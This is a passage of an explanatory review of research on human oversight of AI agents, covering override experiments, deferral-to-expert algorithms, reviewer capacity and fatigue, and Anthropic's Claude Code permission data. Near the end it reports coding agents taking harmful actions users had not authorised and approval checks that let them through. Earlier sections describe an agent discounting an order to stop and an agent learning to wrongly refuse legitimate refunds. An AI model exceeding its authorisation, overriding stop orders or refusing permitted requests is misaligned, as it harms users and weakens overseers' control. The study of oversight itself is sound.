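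Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to be strong evidence. The studies varied widely, and they measured average performance, so they are weak evidence about whether people prevent rare disasters. AI systems have also improved a lot since 2023, so they probably now outperform people on more tasks. If so, a general right to override would lower average accuracy more often than it did in these experiments.

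### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

The supervisor of an agent that acts on a computer has to notice a bad step while the agent is working, which is a different job. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people each completed eight online tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Each website contained one "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share data. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent and could let it continue or skip the task.

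According to the paper's detailed figures, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone on 10 of the 16 websites, equally often on four, and less often on two. But they often avoided the manipulation without noticing it, by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. They also looked mainly at what the agent was looking at. They reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

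In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 websites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Overseers had little room to improve the outcome on the 11, where they avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. The table gives the percentage of people who avoided it on the other five.

| Manipulation | Working alone | Overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
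| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33 | 80 |
| Confusingly worded question | 45 | 82 |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25 | 50 |
| Important information in disguise | 20 | 33 |
| Optional registration that looked compulsory | 40 | 25 |

Each figure comes from about a dozen people, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. Still, the overseers did worst on the sites where an agent working alone would have left the decision to them. An agent can ask at the right moment and still get permission to do the wrong thing. Several participants wanted the agent to point out the important terms or offer a few options, which might help more than another request to confirm.

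### What a wrong override teaches

None of these studies measured what happens when an agent learns from the overrides. The bail algorithm didn't change during the study period, the child-welfare model had learned from records that ended in 2014, and the Operator agent was a recording. Hoffman and colleagues, and Kesavan and Kushwaha, measured only the results of going against a tool's advice. The closest evidence comes from the robots that learned from takeovers, and in the *Q-OIL* experiment many human corrections were no better than the robot's own action.

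A wrong override of a fixed system affects only one decision, but an agent that learns from it may repeat the mistake in every similar case. Whether it does depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if staff are right about 80% of broken-kettle requests and their errors are random, an agent that learns the most common answer for each kind of request will learn the right one and become more accurate than the staff who taught it.

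Suppose staff wrongly refuse every request from outside the state. The agent learns to refuse them too, so the overrides stop. A manager who sees the override rate fall might conclude that the agent has improved, when it has only copied the staff's prejudice.

Even random errors do damage if people check only one kind of decision. Suppose staff review approvals but not refusals, because only approvals cost the shop money. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each override, as the robots in RLIF did. If staff wrongly block 20% of approvals for a kind of request that is always genuine, the average reward is −0.2 for approving and 0 for refusing, since nobody checks refusals. The agent learns to refuse all these customers, although staff would have approved most of them. If staff reviewed refusals with the same accuracy, they would overturn 80% of them, so the average reward for refusing would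 be −0.8 and the agent would go on approving.

Some wrong overrides also prevent anyone from observing that they were wrong. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether the defendant would have committed misconduct if released. An agent that learned from the judges' decisions might count the absence of misconduct as proof that the judge was right.

### Treating an answer as evidence

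An agent can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes by learning how reliable the supervisor is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* develops this idea for numerical forecasts. The agent makes its own estimate, decides whether to pay for an expert's answer, and corrects the answer before using it:

final estimate = expert's answer + correction,

where the correction depends on how far the expert's answer is from the agent's estimate.

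Suppose the refund agent estimates that a repair will cost $60 and an appraiser says $80. If the true cost has usually fallen halfway between the two, the agent subtracts half the difference, $10, from the appraiser's figure, and the final estimate is $70. An appraiser who is always $20 too high would be just as useful as a perfect one once the agent had learned to subtract $20.

The agent has to learn the correction while also deciding whether the expert is worth paying. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can look like a waste of money. If the agent then stops asking, it falls into the same trap as the confident mediator, except that it is now wrong about the expert. The algorithm escapes this trap in three ways:

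1. It learns one correction for each expert and another from all experts together, and mixes the two according to which has worked better for that expert. A new expert therefore doesn't start from nothing.
2. When it estimates what an expert is worth, it gives less weight to results from unfamiliar conditions, where an unfinished correction could mislead it most.
3. It adds a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain, so that it keeps asking them for a while.

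Under the paper's assumptions, total regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. In tests on three weather datasets and one artificial dataset, the method's total cost, including fees, was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best method that used answers unchanged. On one dataset, as the fee rose fiftyfold, the share of rounds in which the method asked for an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%.

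The experts in these tests were simulated sensors and other forecasting programs, whereas human supervisors get tired, change their minds and might resent having their answers adjusted. The method also works only if the true outcome is observed in every round, whether or not an expert was consulted, and if consulting one doesn't affect that outcome. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature meets both conditions, but bail meets neither because the decision itself determines what anyone can observe.

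The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no decisions. In the worked example, the reviewer was right in 73% of disagreements on flagged requests but only 22% on the rest. An agent using these figures would follow the reviewer on flagged requests and keep its own answer on the others. Combining human and agent judgments this way can be more accurate than either alone when their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and AI systems were the most accurate, based on over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases.

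But an agent that may discount its supervisor's answer may also discount an order to stop. That would defeat the purpose of an override, which has to work even when the agent is sure the person is wrong. The shop can prevent this by letting the override always decide the current case, while the agent treats it only as evidence when it learns. A mistaken override would then deny one customer a refund without changing how the agent treats later customers.

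### How to settle the dispute

A randomised trial on an agent already in use could test whether overrides improve outcomes. Whenever a supervisor tried to override a decision that staff could reverse later, software would choose at random whether the override took effect. If every override took effect, the results of the agent's choices would often stay unknown. A reviewer who did not know whether the agent or the supervisor had made each decision would then establish the right answer where possible. The results would show which supervisors improve on the agent, and on what kinds of cases.

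The number of overrides needed to show that a supervisor beats a coin toss depends on how often the supervisor is right. If a supervisor is right in 73% of disagreements, about 35 with known answers would usually be enough. At 55%, it would take nearly 800, which helps explain why it is so hard to pick out the best judges.

To measure the effect on learning, the shop could run two copies of the agent for several months. One would learn from every override as if it were correct, and the other only from answers that staff had checked independently. If the first copy did worse on a fixed set of test cases, it would be learning mistakes from the overrides, even if they improved decisions at the time.

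It would be wrong to let a suspected fatal dose go ahead for the sake of an experiment. So for irreversible decisions, researchers would have to plant known errors in simulated cases, then count how many errors the supervisors stop and how many safe actions they block.

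## How much human attention does supervision need?

Even a supervisor whose overrides improve the outcome has limited time. Some argue that this limit matters less as the agent learns, because each answer settles similar cases in future. Others argue that the need for people stays high, because there are too many cases and they keep changing.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) says Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is 4 million posts per reviewer each month. If the moderation system referred one post in 1,000 to humans, each reviewer would still get 4,000 a month.

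### When questions become rare

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* makes the best case that the need for human attention shrinks over time. Its main algorithm assumes that any case between cases with the same right answer also has that answer. Suppose staff approve refunds below some price and refuse them above it. So far, they have approved requests for $20 and $45 and refused requests for $90 and $150. The agent can then safely approve anything from $20 to $45 and refuse anything from $90 to $150. It asks staff about every other price, and each answer widens one of the two ranges.

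The agent never makes a mistake, and if prices are spread evenly and the cut-off is in the middle, it asks about 25 questions in the first 1,000 requests and only about 28 more in the next 999,000.

The saving shrinks quickly as more numbers are needed to describe each case. With d numbers and T cases, the bound on regret grows like (log T)^d. For a million cases, ignoring constants, the bound is about 14 with one number, 190 with two and 500,000 with five. The paper offers a simpler method for cases that fall into well-separated clusters, where regret depends mainly on the number of possible answers.

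Both results hold only if cases keep coming from the same source. A fraudster could request $67.50, halfway between the two known ranges, and then keep picking the middle of whatever gap each answer left. The agent would have to ask a human nearly every time or accept a steady risk of error.

Ordinary change is a problem too. If the shop lowered its cut-off to $30, the agent would keep approving requests for $40 and never discover the mistake, because it no longer asks about that price. A falling query rate is therefore a good sign only if something else, such as random checks, would reveal that the old answers no longer apply.

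### Sharing a limited number of reviewers

Lykouris and Weng study what happens when reviewers cannot keep up. In their model, the system decides whether to keep or remove each new post, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post the reviewers see next. A reviewer discovers whether the post is harmful and reverses the system's decision if it was wrong. The review becomes a training example for the classifier. None of this happens until a reviewer reaches the post, and a harmful post that the system has kept does damage while it waits.

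The system receives only a post's type, such as text or video. However much it learns, it cannot distinguish a harmful post from a harmless one of the same type, so this uncertainty is aleatoric for the system. The reviewer can resolve it by looking at the post.

Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds for a post's expected harm. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and send those in between to reviewers. This wastes reviewers' time.

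A type of post can be borderline on average and still not be worth reviewing. Suppose half the posts of type A do 0.1 units of harm per period and half do 0.1 units of good. Their average is zero, so a threshold rule sends them for review. In type B, 10% of posts do 5 units of harm per period and 90% do 1 unit of good. Their average is 0.4 units of good, so the rule may keep them all without review. But the harm that review could prevent averages only 0.05 units per post per period for type A, compared with 0.5 for type B.

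Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the length of the review queue. Reviewers get more posts than they can handle at busy times and sit idle at quiet times. Sending every post for review doesn't solve this, because if one post arrives in each period and reviewers can handle only half of them, the queue grows until reviews come too late to matter.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule called BACID, which weighs the loss from leaving a post unreviewed against the delay that a review would cause. It sends a post for review if

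β × average loss per period without review × lifetime of the post ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting.

The lifetime is the number of periods in which people view the post. The weight β is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. With two types and lifetimes of 200 periods, β is 0.05. The left side is then 5 for type B, so BACID sends these posts to reviewers as long as no more than five are waiting. The left side is 0.5 for type A, so BACID sends one only when none is waiting. When reviewers go home and the queue lengthens, the rule becomes more selective without anyone changing a threshold.

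Lykouris and Weng measure regret per period against a planner that knows the arrival rates and staffing and can review posts without queueing delays. Reviewing nothing and reviewing everything can both give regret that grows in proportion to the longest post lifetime. BACID's regret grows with the square root of that lifetime, so lifetimes 100 times as long raise the bound on its regret about tenfold. They also prove that no deterministic rule in a broad class can avoid this square-root growth.

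In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for every lifetime tested, from 50 to 500 periods. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to arrival rates and staffing.

### Labels that optimism fails to collect

BACID requires the average losses, which a new system has to learn from reviews. A common approach is optimism, which assumes that a review is as valuable as the data so far allow. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail with an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but texts stay in circulation much longer. The system therefore assigns a higher value to reviewing texts, and the text queue is always longer than the video queue. Since reviewers work on the longest queue, they never review a video.

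In a simulation of 100,000 periods, about 38,000 videos arrived and the optimistic system reviewed none. With no data, it estimated their average harm at zero and kept them all. Keeping them lost an average of 0.95 per video in each period, while removing them all would have lost 0.05. The system based each review decision only on the benefit to the current post, which was small, even though a handful of reviews would have corrected thousands of later decisions.

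The learning version, OLBACID, adds a second queue for posts whose type the system cannot yet confidently call harmful or harmless on average. Reviewers handle this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so it cannot take up all their time. In the simulation, OLBACID identified videos as mostly harmful early on. Its regret bound is BACID's plus a learning term that shrinks as the square root of the number of periods grows.

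Lykouris and Weng's proof also helps explain the wider dispute. The limit on the number of posts in the learning queue grows with the logarithm of time, so it rises by only 40% between 100,000 periods and 10 million. Reviews that teach the system therefore become a tiny share of the total. Reviews that decide individual posts do not become rare in the same way, because harmful and harmless texts look the same to the system however much it has learned. An agent should therefore need people less and less if its uncertainty is mostly epistemic, but will go on needing them if it is mostly aleatoric.

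The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that the share of harmful posts within each type never changes. If users adopt new slang for abuse, the old labels lose their value and reviewers have to start teaching again.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can hand them to experts. The model itself does not change. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and discovers whether an answer was right only after an expert has reviewed the question. Its algorithm, KL-PBD, builds on a simple rule, which is to send a question to an expert when

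accuracy at that confidence level < 1 − marginal cost of deferral / cost of an error.

This is Chow's rule with a deferral penalty that changes. The penalty for deferring one more question includes the expert's time and the extra delay for everyone behind that question in the queue. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10. If the deferral penalty is 1, the confidence threshold is 0.9, so the system defers a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time. If a backlog raises the deferral penalty to 4, the threshold falls to 0.6 and the system gives the model's answer instead.

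A long queue can lower the threshold sharply. The paper's tests set the cost of an error at 1, of a review at 0.25, and of each queued question at 0.03 per round, and the experts finished a question in 35% of rounds. In the last round, the threshold is then 0.69 with an empty queue but only 0.09 with seven questions waiting. A system this busy would release answers that are probably wrong by its own estimates. This may be acceptable for a refund chatbot, but a hospital would need a fallback for busy periods, or an error cost high enough to keep the threshold up.

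Accepting an answer brings no feedback, so KL-PBD estimates the model's accuracy pessimistically, using the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, but its first four reviewed answers are all right. A system that used the plain average would estimate 100% accuracy and stop deferring, like the confident mediator. In a run of 100,000 questions, KL-PBD would estimate only 3%, and it would take nearly 40 right answers in a row for its estimate to pass 69%.

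Pessimism about the model, like optimism about the value of reviews, makes the system ask for human input more often. Here, pessimism doesn't cause the problem that arose with the videos, because the queue has a fixed maximum length and only a few requests can be waiting for an answer at once.

With K confidence levels and T questions, KL-PBD's regret is at most on the order of K × log T / γ if every level's accuracy is at least γ away from the thresholds. In the worst case, it grows with the square root of K × T, up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in general. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who already knows the accuracies, and that policy also keeps sending questions to experts. A system with low regret therefore wastes little expert time but may still need a lot of it.

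The tests used school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, with small Qwen models that answered each question 20 times. Confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On mathematics, confidence was a useful guide, and a rule that took it at face value did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, confidence was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The face-value rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD, which did best in all six combinations of model and dataset.

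Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered immediately, and usually helped a great deal when they were slower. The "experts" were stored answers that were always correct, so the tests did not measure how tired or mistaken reviewers would affect the results.

### Experts who come and go

Real experts work in shifts, leave, and vary in reliability. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the pool of experts change in every round. The system either answers itself or picks an available expert, then learns only whether that choice was right and what it cost. It sometimes chooses at random so that it can detect when an expert it has stopped consulting would now do better.

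Total regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, or as its square root under a stronger condition. Ignoring constants, the first rate gives an average regret of 0.1 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. So an agent can still learn with a changing staff, but the changes can slow its learning. Regret is measured against the best fixed rule of a simple kind, which weighs the details of each case. If an expert's accuracy drops for reasons those details don't reflect, such as a bad night's sleep, even that rule may keep consulting the expert.

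Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, consider a limit on each person's or model's share of the work. They prove that the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus a "shadow price", which is higher for those whose time is scarcer. Suppose a radiologist can read 10% of scans and a model reads the rest. The radiologist should get the scans where they have the largest advantage over the model, which may not be the hardest ones:

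| Scan | Model's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Unusual | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Blurred | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

An agent that asked whenever it was unsure would send the blurred scan first and gain almost nothing.

The system keeps a running count for each reader and uses it to learn the penalty for choosing them. With a 10% target, every scan sent to the radiologist adds 0.9 to their count and every other scan subtracts 0.1, down to a minimum of zero. A high count makes the system less likely to choose the radiologist. In tests with people, language models and other classifiers, this approach did better than assigning cases at random within the same limits. The hospital still has to choose the 10% target, because the method shows how to use a given amount of attention well but not how much is enough.

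### A model of tired reviewers

So far, reviewing more cases has caused delay but has not made reviewers less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. A program gives each action of a coding agent a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, after which their reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, they would catch 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

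Turan applied this model to 125 actions, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, more oversight eventually makes the system less safe. Suppose the reviewer is already tiring, 20 dangerous actions are still to come, and one more review lowers the chance of catching each of them by 2 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 0.4 catches, so the review is worth making only if there is more than a 40% chance that the action is dangerous and the reviewer catches it.

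As Turan makes clear, this result rests on an assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewers took part. If people tired more slowly or recovered after a break, the safest share would be higher, possibly even 100%. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing.

### How people supervise software agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

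A careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may pay more attention because plans come up less often. Either way, people seem to think more carefully about a few important choices than about frequent small ones.

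Anthropic also tested attention directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click through requests from the start.

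The drop fits Turan's idea of fatigue, but fatigue does not explain why about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session. Asking less often would therefore not be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

An automated check that used a separate model to judge each action blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. For commands like these, human approval of every action took a great deal of attention and added almost nothing to the automated check.

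These results warrant caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to make the automated check the default. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and Anthropic did not consider it a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

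Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions were not random samples, and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

Even with the check in place, the software goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This saves human attention for sessions where something has probably gone wrong.

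As people gain experience, they also seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. New users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that this share rises with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

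This is some evidence against the idea that experience simply reduces the need for people. But the software still asked for approval by default when Anthropic gathered these figures, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would call for more interruptions. The figures also describe people learning about an agent, which is different from an agent learning from people.

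### What a long deployment would have to record

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow online learning agents for a year or more and record both how often the agents query people and how many errors they miss. Each of the studies above measures only one of the two. The query rate alone can mislead, as these invented figures for the refund agent show. The last column assumes that people answer every query correctly.

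| Period | Requests | Queries | Error rate when acting alone | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 80 |
| A year later, agent has learned | 10,000 | 500 | 1% | 95 |
| A year later, agent is overconfident | 10,000 | 500 | 4% | 380 |
| A year later, shop has grown | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 950 |

In all three later cases, the share of requests that reach a person has fallen from 20% to 5%. The agent needs less help than before only in the first case. In the second, it fails to ask for help when it should, and in the third, the staff have two and a half times as much work as before. Random checks would distinguish the first two cases, since a sample of 500 decisions would contain about 5 errors in the first case and 20 in the second.

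The shop would also need to record how long staff spend on each query and how often they catch errors planted among the routine cases. Otherwise a reviewer who had stopped reading would look efficient. These records would be most informative after a change, such as a new product line or refund policy. If queries rose after each change and then fell back while the rate of missed errors stayed low, that would be good evidence that learning reduces the need for people. If queries stayed high, or fell while missed errors rose, the shop would have to plan for a permanent staff of reviewers or let the agent decide fewer kinds of cases.
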